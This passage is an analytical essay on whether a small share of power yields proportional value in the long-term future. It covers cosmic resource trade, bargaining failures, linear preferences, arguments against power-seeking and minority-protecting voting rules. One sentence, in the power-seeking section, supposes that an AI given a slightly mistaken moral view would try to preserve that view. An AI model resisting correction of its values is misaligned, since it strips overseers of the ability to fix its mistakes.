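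This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, even though V(*s*) is concave and the share *s* still varies, because the number of rivals also varies and value is convex in that number. If there are ten of each to start with, gaining or losing five bodhisattvas moves value from 0.50 to 0.60 or 0.33, an average of 0.47. Losing or gaining five rivals moves it to 0.67 or 0.40, an average of 0.53. With independent draws, the two effects cancel exactly. The variance that OscarD worried about therefore doesn't lower expected value on this plateau, where value depends only on what fraction of those who want distant resources are bodhisattvas, and is linear in that fraction.

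Below the plateau, the whole loss comes from groups made up entirely of easygoers. This is close to Forethought's original worry that the correct view might have no representative, but the two risks differ in size. With 10,000 powerholders, there is a 37% chance that none is a bodhisattva, yet expected value is only 14% below its maximum, because a smaller group may also contain no rivals. At this size, there is a 23% chance that the group has at least one bodhisattva and no rivals, in which case the bodhisattvas get all the distant galaxies.

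Having more powerholders can't make up for an unfavourable ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in a hundred is a rival, expected value levels off at just under 1%, and about 450 powerholders are enough to reach 99% of that level. How much the model supports spreading power widely therefore depends largely on how common each type is, which is a separate question.

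For variance to be harmless, the draws must also be independent. Suppose that rivals are certain to hold 1% of power and that a single political struggle will decide whether bodhisattvas hold 2% or nothing, with easygoers holding the rest. If the odds are even, the expected value of the future is 0.33 however many powerholders there are, compared with 0.50 if bodhisattvas were certain to hold 1%.

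### Why worthwhile bargains fail

All these gains depend on people making deals that would benefit them, and people often don't. Tomasik asks why animals fight when they could estimate who would win and divide the prize accordingly. Two equally matched bull seals could evenly split a harem of a hundred cows and avoid injury. He suggests that such arrangements may be hard to evolve, that the animals may disagree about who would win, or that compromises are common but less noticeable than fights.

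Opposing charities are a closer parallel. Ord proposed in 2008 that they redirect some of the money that would otherwise cancel out to a cause both sides support, but Tomasik knew of no organisation that had done so. This may be because each side overestimates its own effectiveness, or because the weaker one refuses an exchange rate that would reveal its weakness. Charities may also do other work that their opponents don't cancel out, and some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on. Ord describes Repledge, a website that tried to arrange such deals between Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 US presidential election. It closed before any deals took place, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. This record is discouraging for moral trade today, though several of the causes are specific to current institutions or modest stakes.

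War is a harder case because the stakes are high and governments have strong reasons to bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tries to explain why they fight anyway. He begins with two states that can divide $100 peacefully or go to war at a cost of $20 each. Each has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so war is worth $30 to each on average, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, if the first side wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first side a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Dislike of risk widens this bargaining range. If both sides dislike risk, there are deals that both prefer even when fighting costs nothing.

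Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to settle. One is that each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and a reason to exaggerate both. If both states in the example were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 of the $100, and no split would satisfy them. Something similar could happen in a sale of galaxies. An easygoer with no use for distant space could claim to value it highly to raise the price, and the buyer might not be able to tell that the claim was false. If enough sellers held out like this, some trades that would benefit both sides would never happen.

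The other reason is that states may be unable to make binding promises. Powell (2006) connects such failures with large, rapid shifts in power, including cases where the thing in dispute is a source of future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The Milky Way bargain looks vulnerable to this problem because it leaves the utilitarians with almost 20 billion galaxies and everyone else with one, which the utilitarians could later seize too. Good intentions might not stop them. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't harm anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, would imply that their followers shouldn't keep their side. A majority that foresaw this would be sensible to keep its galaxies, even if it had no other use for them.

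Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation weaker because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. He also reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even in these disputes. Sacred values may be harder to bargain over. Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money to give up something sacred makes them less willing to compromise, although they may accept another sacred value in return. Someone who regards untouched space as sacred and refuses every offer is in effect one of Forethought's rivals, even if she wants little for herself.

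Distance would also make an agreement to divide the universe hard to negotiate and enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million to get back. Inspectors could check that people in distant galaxies were keeping their promises, but the inhabitants might destroy them, and it isn't clear who would intervene. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Even then, the parties or their successors would have to keep the agreement for billions of years while their technology and perhaps their values changed.

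### What enforceable contracts would fix

The main reply to these objections is that advanced technology could remove many of the obstacles. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible, so that the parties wouldn't have to trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the costs of arranging trades could be tiny compared with the gains. Enormous numbers of AI delegates could spend as long as necessary searching for deals that people would never think of.

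If such contracts worked, they would largely solve the problems of factual trust and commitment. The utilitarians could bind themselves and their successors never to attack the Milky Way, perhaps by sending out only probes that couldn't. That would remove the majority's main reason for refusing the trade. It might also reduce the problems of distance, because the restraint would be built into the probes rather than enforced by a congress millions of light years away. But nobody has built such a contract, and assuming that one could bind changing minds for billions of years is a much stronger assumption than assuming that one could bind a company for a decade.

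Enforcement would do less about private information. A contract can hold a seller to a price but can't show whether she would have accepted a lower one. AI systems might make motives easier to verify, although people who gain from hiding theirs would have reason to refuse inspection. Counterfactual trust might matter less than it does for Victoria and Paul if everyone already had recognised claims to space. The buyer would then know that the seller would keep her galaxies without a deal, so he would only have to decide whether they were worth the price. Contracts wouldn't make anyone sell what she held sacred, and the ability to make binding commitments could also help extortionists.

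The value curve can remain strongly concave even if trade usually fails. Suppose that Forethought's auction takes place with probability *t*, and that otherwise people with good values get only what is proportional to their power, either by using their own share of resources or by taking a chance in a costless contest for everything. Then

V(*s*) = *t* × *s*/(*s* + *r*) + (1 − *t*) × *s*.

If rivals hold 1% of power and trade has only a 10% chance of working, a 1% share is worth 5.9% of the best achievable future and a 10% share is worth 18.1%. The 1% share is worth almost six times its proportion, but a share ten times as large is worth only about three times as much. A destructive war after failed negotiations would lower both figures. The rivals' share of power matters even more than the chance that trade works. If rivals held 90% of power, a 1% share would be worth only 1.1% even if every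 possible trade went through.

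## The case that a share is worth exactly its proportion

In Forethought's auction, a small share of power buys a large part of the universe because most people have no use for distant galaxies. Suppose instead that every powerholder has linear preferences, so that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to her, and that each wants to fill space with something different. Someone who would fill a galaxy with copies of herself will trade it only for something worth as much to her, which in practice means another galaxy. Each group therefore ends up with about what it started with, and people with good values who hold 1% of power achieve 1% of what the future could be worth.

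Forethought thinks mutual gains are especially unlikely when the prevailing views are linear and don't discount the future. Most of the reasons for trade in the previous section disappear in that case. Nobody would give up more to get nearby galaxies or to get resources early. Nobody would want insurance either, because a person with linear preferences is indifferent between one galaxy for certain and a 50% chance of two. But linear preferences alone don't rule out trade. Tomasik's two factions could still exchange planets for stars, since each needs a different raw material. For the curve to be straight, powerholders must also roughly agree on the relative value of different resources. They might if all their projects amounted to running computations on matter and energy.

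If value is linear in the share of power held by people with good values, a bottleneck makes the outcome more variable but leaves its expected value unchanged, as the lottery model showed. Someone who cares only about expected value should then give up nothing to avoid a ruler picked by lot, though they could still object that the lottery is unfair.

The curve can also be linear without starting at zero. Suppose people with good values would consider their rivals' projects 30% as good as their own best use of the same resources. Then V(*s*) = 0.3 + 0.7*s*, so the future is worth 0.307 with a 1% share and 0.37 with a 10% share. Ten times the power makes the future only about a fifth better, but the curve is still linear, so a bottleneck still doesn't lower the future's expected value.

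### How many rivals it takes to straighten the curve

The auction model can show how common linear preferences must be before the curve is nearly straight. Let ρ be the fraction of other people's power that belongs to rivals, who want the same distant resources for something else. Rivals then hold a share ρ(1 − *s*) of all power, and the earlier formula becomes

V(*s*) = *s*/(*s* + ρ(1 − *s*)).

When *s* is much smaller than ρ, this is approximately *s*/ρ. A small share is therefore worth about ten times its proportion if a tenth of other people's power belongs to rivals, twice its proportion if half of it does, and exactly its proportion if all of it does.

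The effect of a bottleneck shrinks in the same way. The table shows the expected value of the future for groups of different sizes, using the lottery from earlier sections with one person in a hundred having good values.

| Rivals among people without good values | 1 powerholder | 10 powerholders | Very many powerholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.503 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.092 |
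| 50% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When rivals are rare, replacing a very large group with a single ruler loses 98% of the expected value. When half of the others are rivals, it loses about 50%, and having ten powerholders avoids nearly all of that loss. When nine in ten are rivals, it loses only about 10%. Forethought similarly concludes that a few highly motivated people with the correct values add little if more than 10% of powerholders are rivals.

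Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, about ten in N of the people with approximately linear preferences will be altruists. For example, if altruists are one in a thousand of everyone, they would be one in a hundred of the people who want distant resources. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people do. Trade would then multiply a small altruistic share by about ten, which is a large premium but far less than the hundredfold or thousandfold gains possible when rivals are very rare. Altruists also disagree with one another, so the correct view's share could be much smaller.

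### Why hybrid goods help little

People who want the same galaxies could still use them jointly by making something they both value highly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that such hybrid goods can't do much for two equal parties with linear preferences. Suppose each controls one galaxy and neither values what the other would do alone. Without a deal, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. Even if they filled both galaxies with a hybrid 99.999% as good as each party's ideal, each would get just under two galaxies' worth.

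If *n* equal parties adopt a hybrid that achieves a fraction *h* of the ideal on every view, each party's value is multiplied by *nh*. Multiplying everyone's value by a hundred would take at least a hundred parties and a single good that was close to ideal for all of them. Forethought doesn't expect such a good to exist in most cases.

But each new party adds another demand. Suppose each one after the first makes the hybrid 10% worse on every view. Two parties would then gain a factor of 1.8, and ten would gain a factor of 3.9, the most that any number could achieve. A hundred parties who insisted on a single hybrid would each get only 0.3% of what they would have had by keeping their resources. If each new party reduced quality by only 1%, a hundred parties could gain a factor of 37.

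These limits assume that everybody gains equally, so they don't settle how much a small minority could gain. The minority can make a separate deal with each group, so it doesn't need one good that pleases a hundred of them. Suppose again that it gives some of its resources to a larger group, which makes just enough of a two-way hybrid to be no worse off. This multiplies the minority's value by up to *h*/(1 − *h*). The multiplier is 9 in the earlier example, where *h* was 0.9, but only 1.5 if *h* is 0.6, and there is no gain if *h* is 0.5 or less. The minority also gets this much only if it captures the whole gain from the deal. If the larger group captures it all instead, V(*s*) = *s* however good the hybrid is.

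So the argument for a straight line depends partly on whether hybrids between two views would usually be poor. Forethought gives a reason to think they would be. Someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences agree about a great deal today, because things like health serve both aims. As technology lets people optimise more precisely, the best lives on each view could become very different. The life with the most pleasure might be a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. If the best use of resources on each view is this specific, a compromise could fall far short of the ideal on both views.

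People whose values seem close can have the least to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but favor different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. No single act worships both deities in the way Annie and Bob want, so they compete for everything that could be used for worship. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who might let them worship as they liked if they looked after the forests. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best could be in Annie and Bob's position on a cosmic scale.

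This doesn't mean that anyone should prefer to share the universe with people who have very different values. Annie may think that worshipping Bob's deity is better than not worshipping at all. If so, she gets some value from Bob's share even without a deal, so her value curve starts higher but stays straight.

### Why linear preferences might come to dominate

Few people today seem to want ever more galaxies, so the argument needs a reason to expect that powerful people in the future will. One reason is that great wealth satisfies a person's other wants. Economists represent a person with both limited and unlimited wants by a quasilinear utility function, U = *f*(*x*) + *ky*. Here *x* is spending on things she gradually tires of, *y* is spending on things she never tires of, *f* is concave, and *k* is the constant value of each extra dollar of *y*.

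Forethought uses an example in which *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x* and *k* is 0.025. Another dollar of food, shelter and ordinary luxuries is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 once she has spent $400. She therefore spends her first $400 on these and every further dollar on the want that never diminishes. That want would get a fifth of a $500 budget, 96% of a $10,000 budget, and nearly all of a budget in the trillions. A smaller *k* delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. If *k* were a thousand times smaller, she would switch at $400 million, which might still be trivial for people whom Forethought expects to be millions or even billions of times richer than today's decision-makers.

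Some people hope this will make the future altruistic, because moral aims seem harder to exhaust than selfish ones. But selfish wants can also be linear. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Forethought adds that some wants are limited for each person but not for a group. A person who wants to be the richest in the world will be satisfied when she is, but if a thousand people want this, no amount of resources will satisfy them all. Today's very rich give away only a small part of their income, so they offer little evidence that wealth makes people altruistic.

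People with limited wants may also trade their resources away. Forethought expects them to avoid risky strategies with higher rewards, such as giving up secure resources near Earth for more distant ones that others might already occupy. A person who needs only one galaxy would trade a 20% chance of ten galaxies for a guaranteed one. A buyer with linear preferences would accept, because she gives up one galaxy and expects to get two. After many such deals, people with linear preferences would hold most of the universe.

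Both arguments predict that people with linear preferences will control most resources, but they have opposite implications for the value curve. If easygoers become rich enough to satisfy their other wants and only linear wants remain, they become rivals before any bargaining, and the curve gets straighter. If people with limited wants sell their distant galaxies, some of the buyers can be people with good values, so a small share can be worth more than its proportion. Evidence that people with linear preferences will eventually control most resources therefore doesn't show that the curve is straight. We would also need to know whether the people who hold power before trade already have those preferences.

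The timing of the bargain therefore matters. Forethought observes that if people bargained over the future now, those with quasilinear preferences might get most of what they wanted by securing goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants would be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. An early agreement could give people with good values most of the distant universe on terms that nobody would accept later.

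Patience could also increase the share of wealth held by people with linear preferences, because those who care as much about the far future as about the present have more reason to save. If two groups start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 3% a year while the other's grows by 2%, the first will hold 62% of the total after fifty years and 99% after five hundred. But this process may be too slow to matter if people make lasting decisions soon, and patient people can have selfish goals, such as saving for centuries to build temples to themselves.

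Reflection may also make moral views more linear. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* cites a result from population ethics, which studies how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Among views that satisfy standard technical conditions, only those that are linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, are separable, meaning that the value of doing good here doesn't depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Many people find separability attractive because it seems absurd that the happiness of an ancient civilisation should affect whether we ought to help someone today. Even those who reject it may act as though value were linear because, as we saw earlier, a smooth concave curve is almost straight over the small part that humanity can affect.

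These arguments might persuade a philosopher but not a powerholder who prefers a pleasant life near home. They also concern only moral preferences, so they don't show that anyone's selfish wants will be linear. The prospect of great wealth is the more important reason to take linear rivals seriously, because it requires only that each powerholder has at least one want that can never be fully satisfied. Such people might still cooperate if they also shared some weaker common goal, a possibility we miss if we consider only bargains over private projects.

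### If most value lies in things few people want

The proportional view would be much more worrying if good values were extremely rare. According to the hypothesis of moral power laws, they probably are. The hypothesis is that a few of the things people might want to create are many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest, and that hardly anyone wants those few.

The argument starts from how much technology will expand people's choices. Nobody today can create a mind very different from those that evolution produced, but people may eventually be able to create almost any mind that physics allows. Evolution gives us little reason to think that human minds are close to the best of these. If pleasure is what matters, for instance, brains that evolved to find food and mates are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce it. But people are attached to human minds and familiar places,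 and may use the resources of other stars to make more of them. That would also be a problem if variety matters, because a thousand identical paradises might be worth little more than one.

Forethought examines a closely related claim, the "extremity of the best", which says roughly that the best uses of resources produce, on average, over a thousand times as much value per unit as the other worthwhile uses people are likely to choose. Forethought warns against inferring this from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal fail to make a car, but car factories reliably produce cars because people design them to.

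The evidence about experiences is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too.

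Forethought also asks readers to imagine choosing between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten years of no net value otherwise. Preferring the guarantee suggests that the best possible experiences are less than a thousand times better than the best familiar ones. But people may be unable to imagine what they would be giving up, since humans did not evolve to experience the greatest possible happiness. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right because these reports and intuitions are weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet.

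The claim affects the height of the value curve more than its shape. Suppose there is no trade and ordinary uses of resources are worth a thousandth of the best. Then

V(*s*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)/1000.

Suppose people with good values hold a millionth of all power, and the future would be worth 1 if they held all of it. If ordinary uses of resources are worth a thousandth of the best uses, the future is worth about 0.001, and 99.9% of that value comes from other people's ordinary projects. If ordinary uses are worth a billionth of the best, the future is worth about 0.000001, and nearly all of that comes from the people with good values. In both cases, value rises in a straight line with their share of power. A thousandfold difference would make the future disappointing, but the difference has to be far larger before almost all the value depends on the few people who want the best things.

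The power-law hypothesis still allows a good future if trade works well. Environmentalists who want to protect living planets need only a small part of the cosmos, and could sell their claims to the rest. The expected value of the future is at least the chance of such ideal trade multiplied by the share of resources it would give to people who want the best things. If trade had a 10% chance of working and would give those people half of all resources, the expected value would be at least 5%, which is fifty thousand times what a one-in-a-million share would achieve by itself. But this works only if most other people don't want the distant stars.

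People who can't buy many stars may be able to make cheaper trades. Forethought suggests that even if most people cared little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority who did care could pay the majority to improve it, as long as the improvement cost the majority little. The minority would then get some of what it valued from other people's projects. How much it got would depend on whether a happy digital worker was nearly as valuable as the best possible mind or, as the power-law hypothesis implies, worth almost nothing in comparison.

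### Whether to seek power for your own values

Forethought rejects the argument that you should get as much power as you can if your values are rare and the future's value is proportional to your share of power. According to that argument, nobody else will use resources well by your standards and trade won't help, so the future is good only to the extent that you control it. Forethought responds by considering how far people's values would converge if they reflected under good conditions.

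Beings who start with different preferences might almost never converge. Humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Or a fairly large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems might all converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people commonly expect convergence among humans alone, but that it is the least plausible of these possibilities. If only a very particular future is close to the best, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for one view, would have to lead people to agree, and it would probably lead other kinds of minds to the same view.

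They then compare what a person could achieve in the two remaining cases. Without convergence, increasing someone's share of all power a hundredfold from a billionth would add about one part in a million to the value of the future, as in the example near the start. That example includes a tenfold premium. On a strictly proportional curve, which has no premium, the same increase would add only one part in ten million.

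Forethought supposes that, with broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential, for an expected value of 8%. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, which equals the gain from a hundredfold increase in personal power. Raising the value of a surviving future by one part in a million would add almost as much. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to either goal could achieve more than this, so cooperative work would be worth more than seeking power.

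That last step is a judgement about what one career can achieve, and Forethought gives no evidence for it. The comparison also depends on how likely each case is. If you think there is a 90% chance of no convergence and a 10% chance of broad convergence, and that each strategy works only in its own case, cooperative work would have to add more than nine parts in a million to be the better choice. That might still be achievable, but someone almost certain that nobody would ever share her values would need a much larger effect.

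Forethought's second argument, which it considers much more debatable, is that you might care more about what happens if values converge. MacAskill thinks he is more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos in that case, and that without convergence his reflective preferences would probably be closer to common sense. Someone who would want to maximise the same thing either way has no such reason to give convergence extra weight.

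According to a Forethought footnote, the arithmetic fails for people who are already extremely powerful. On a proportional curve, someone who increased their share of world power a hundredfold from one ten-thousandth would gain nearly 1% of all potential value, about ten thousand times the gain in the original example. Hardly any cooperative project could offer that much. The argument is therefore weakest for the people most able to create a bottleneck, although it may still persuade the many others whose help they would need.

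*Considerations for growing the pie*, a short forum post, gives five reasons to increase the total value available to everyone rather than your own share. One is the point about convergence. This reason still holds if you are sure your moral view is correct, because you could also expect others to discover that it is. It fails only if you are sure they won't listen.

Another reason is that you might be wrong. The post compares giving power to yourself or your friends with giving it to thoughtful people who may go on disagreeing with you about important matters. *How to make the future better* makes a related point about the aims developers should give AI systems. An AI given a slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning may correct the mistake, but one given a slightly mistaken moral view will probably try to preserve that view. Neither point can persuade someone who is certain that her view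 is correct, though she may be wrong to be certain.

The post's author also gives some direct weight to what other people would want after reflection. Someone can ignore this reason too if she is sure of a view that gives no weight to other people's preferences. If her view does give them weight, being sure of it strengthens the reason.

The remaining two reasons apply even to someone who is certain their values are right. The practical one is that altruistic projects depend on other people's support, and people are more willing to support a project they think is good than an attempt to impose someone else's values on them. They will resist a power grab even if the person behind it is right.

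The other reason comes from decision theory. Everyone can spend effort on increasing the total or on taking a larger share, and everyone would prefer that they all increase the total. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Confidence in your own values doesn't help, because the other side may be just as confident in theirs. If other people reason as you do, your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. But this won't persuade someone who counts only what her choice causes and expects nothing in return.

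The author tentatively thinks that seeking power to promote a compromise between many people's values, instead of your own values, would remove the decision-theoretic objection, most of the objection about other people's values and some of the worry about being wrong. It would do nothing about the argument from convergence and little about the practical objection, since other people may not trust anyone who claims to be taking power on their behalf.

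The author also concedes that people should put some effort into defending their share. A commenter went further, arguing that the people who gain most are often those who praise cooperation while arranging to take everything at the end. Free-software licences offer one defence, because they stop a project's leader from shutting out the contributors once the work is finished. So even someone who accepts the case for cooperation has reason to want such rules in place before the work begins.

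## The case that a small share is worth less than its proportion

If the value curve is convex, people with good values should prefer a one-in-ten chance of total control to a sure tenth of world power. The same holds if any share below some threshold achieves almost nothing. A bottleneck would then raise the expected value of the future, because it occasionally gives a small minority everything instead of always giving it a little. The curve could have either shape because of what people value or how they make decisions together.

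### Increasing returns

Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, a brain made from half of it would be worth (M/2)², or ¼M². A 50% chance of getting all of it is worth ½M², twice as much, so this person would choose the gamble over an even split. A 10% chance of getting all of it would be worth ten times as much as a sure 10% share.

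Tomasik thinks people like this are rare, but his only evidence is his observation that people usually satisfy their most important concerns first. Another reason to discount the case is that the square applies to the size of one brain. Once brains reach their largest workable size, more matter can only make more of them. If that limit were one galaxy, a group with 1% of the 20 billion galaxies within reach could build 200 million of the largest brains, and value would be proportional to its share. The curve stays convex only if a single mind could use a large part of all the matter there is, and signals would take many millions of years to cross a mind that big.

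A person with increasing returns also doesn't need a dictator, because she could stake her 10% of resources against everyone else's 90%, with a 10% chance of winning. People with linear preferences would be indifferent to this bet, so a small payment would persuade them to accept. If lotteries can be enforced, a share is therefore worth at least roughly its proportion, even to her. The bet fails if the others have limited wants and refuse to risk what they have, but such people would probably sell distant galaxies cheaply.

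### Majority rule and bans

Voting is a more likely source of convexity. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) describes 100 citizens who vote on three proposals. A group of 55 wants all three to pass, and the other 45 want all three to fail. Passing them is worth 3, 2 and 1 points to each member of the larger group, while blocking them is worth 1, 2 and 3 points to each member of the smaller one. Under majority rule all three pass, so each member of the majority gets 6 points and each member of the minority gets none. The third proposal passes even though it gives the majority only 55 points in total and blocking it would give the minority 135. The minority would lose any number of further votes in the same way.

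If a majority vote decides every use of resources, the value curve stays at zero until people with good values hold more than half the votes, then jumps to one. Here *s* must mean their share of the votes, because a group that loses every vote directs no resources, however many members it has.

Owning property protects a minority only if the majority lets it use that property as it likes. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. As an analogy, MacAskill notes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy. The analogy is imperfect because many supporters of these bans fear the drugs' harms rather than being indifferent to them, but a future majority might also have strong feelings about strange new kinds of minds. If the best uses of resources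 were illegal and the legal ones were worth a thousandth as much, the future would be worth 0.001 whether people with good values owned 1% of the galaxies or 49%.

### When a single ruler beats a committee

Majority rule can reverse the earlier result about bottlenecks. Suppose that 10% of people have good values, a lottery picks the powerholders, and a majority of them decides everything. A single ruler has a 10% chance of having good values. In a group of three, at least two members must have good values. There are three ways for exactly two to have them, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and a 0.001 chance that all three do, which makes 2.8% in total. In a group of five, the chance of a good majority is 0.9%. Since the future has its full value if the majority has good values and no value otherwise, these chances are also its expected value as a share of the maximum.

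| Powerholders | 10% have good values | 40% have good values | 60% have good values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 32% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 2% | 98% |

A larger group helps people with good values only if they are more than half of the population. Replacing one ruler with three changes the chance of a good majority by

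3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

which is negative when *p* is below one half and positive when it is above. This is the logic of the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, a larger jury makes things worse.

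People usually cite Condorcet's theorem in favour of large electorates, but it assumes that voters are trying to answer the same question. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give everyone what they want from procedures that combine everyone's best guesses about what is right. If nearly everyone wanted to do the right thing and could usually recognise it, majority rule would work well even if nobody started with the correct view. If people vote for what they want, the result depends on how many already want the right thing. In discussing moral trade, Forethought considers cases where only a minority, though at least about one person in a million, would come to hold the correct view and act on it. In such cases, a larger electorate makes a good majority less likely.

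Uncertainty about the fraction of people with good values can still favour a large group. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 60% of people have good values and a 50% chance that nobody does. A single ruler then has a 30% chance of having good values, while a very large electorate has a 50% chance of having a good majority. So under majority rule, an average below one half isn't enough to justify a bottleneck, because good values might still turn out to be widespread.

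### Where on an S-shaped curve a gamble pays

Real politics is less exact than a step at 50%. Some people don't vote, alliances change, and a group with 45% support sometimes wins. Averaging over such accidents turns the step into an S-shaped curve, which is convex at first and concave later. One formula with this shape is

V(*s*) = *s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

The curve gives a value of 0.012 for a 10% share, 0.16 for 30%, 0.50 for 50% and 0.84 for 70%. A fair gamble on total control is better than a sure share wherever the curve lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which here is at any share below one half.

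The best prize to gamble for is a 71% share of power, rather than total control. The line from the origin that just touches the top of this curve meets it at that share, where the future is already worth 0.85. A group with 10% of power does best with a 14% chance of holding 71% and an 86% chance of holding nothing. That gamble is worth 0.121, while a 10% chance of total control is worth 0.100 and keeping the 10% share is worth 0.012. Even a group with 60% of power can gain from gambling. Keeping its share is worth 0.69 and a fair gamble for total control is worth 0.60, but an 85% chance of holding 71% is worth 0.72. A group needs more than 71% of power before every fair gamble lowers expected value.

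### Trading votes

Legislators have long traded votes, but a minority can use such trades to win the issues it cares about most only if each side has a vote that could change a result. In the example with 55 and 45 citizens, the minority has no such vote to offer. Casella and colleagues point out that the majority already wins every issue, so any deal that let the minority win even one would make every member of the majority worse off.

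Even voters who have something to offer may lose from trading. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes an example by the political scientists Riker and Brams in which three voters face six proposals. Without trades, all six pass and each voter gets 2 points. Each pair of voters then makes a trade that defeats two proposals. Both traders gain 2 points and the third voter loses 6. After all three trades, each voter has gained 2 points twice and lost 6 once, and so ends with 0 points instead of 2.

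Vote trading is more promising when the majority is divided. Suppose three equal groups each have a project that would benefit them by 5 points and harm each of the other groups by 2. Each project would lose a separate vote by two groups to one. If a single bill contained all three, each group would gain 5 points and lose 4, so all of them would support it. The step at one half assumes that everyone without good values votes together, but a galaxy-collector and a nature-lover may have as little in common with each other as with a utilitarian. People with good values might then find allies, even with only a tenth of the votes.

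In a model that Casella and Macé report, a known majority and a known minority buy and sell votes on one decision. On each side, the person who cares most tries to buy control, and everyone else sells. In a very large electorate, the minority wins about half the time, whatever its share of the voters, so a minority of 1% would win about fifty times as often as its proportion. However, this is more often than would maximize the two sides' total benefit, and one buyer ends up with a majority of the votes, which creates a new bottleneck. When researchers tested the model with groups of two and three people, an open market gave the minority too many victories and produced a lower total payoff than majority rule. Bargaining between the two groups' leaders produced a higher total payoff than majority rule, but the minority won too rarely.

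### Voting rules that register intensity

A minority with nothing to trade can still win under a rule that lets people cast more votes on what matters most to them. Under storable votes, each person receives some extra votes to distribute over a series of decisions. The minority can save its votes for an issue it cares about strongly, and will win if the majority cares little about that issue and has used its votes elsewhere.

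Casella and colleagues tested storable votes with students at three American universities. In most sessions, a majority of three faced a minority of two. Each person voted on two proposals in a row, with one regular vote for each and two bonus votes to use on either. A computer randomly set how much each result was worth to each voter, from 1 to 100 points, and the students played 15 to 30 rounds for real money. Under majority rule, the minority would never have won. With storable votes, it won 22% to 26% of decisions when its members shared the same stakes, and about 15% when each member's stakes were drawn separately.

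These victories reduced the group's total payoff little or not at all. Measured as a share of the greatest possible improvement over random decisions, total payoffs under storable votes were 2 percentage points higher than under majority rule when group members shared the same stakes and 10 points lower when they didn't. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, estimated the effect of adding a bonus vote to real contests by repeatedly resampling people's responses. A minority with especially intense preferences had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it did, total welfare rose 85% to 95% of the time.

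The experiments covered minorities of 40% or more, and a tenth of voters would be in a much weaker position. In the equilibrium the researchers tested, a minority whose members share the same stakes never wins either of the two proposals unless it has at least 40% of the voters. If their stakes differ, it needs more than a quarter. With only two proposals and two bonus votes, the rule therefore lowers the share of voters a minority needs to win, but a minority below that share still never wins. Casella and colleagues prove that with enough bonus votes, any minority of at least two people can win sometimes, but they don't show that it would win in proportion to its size.

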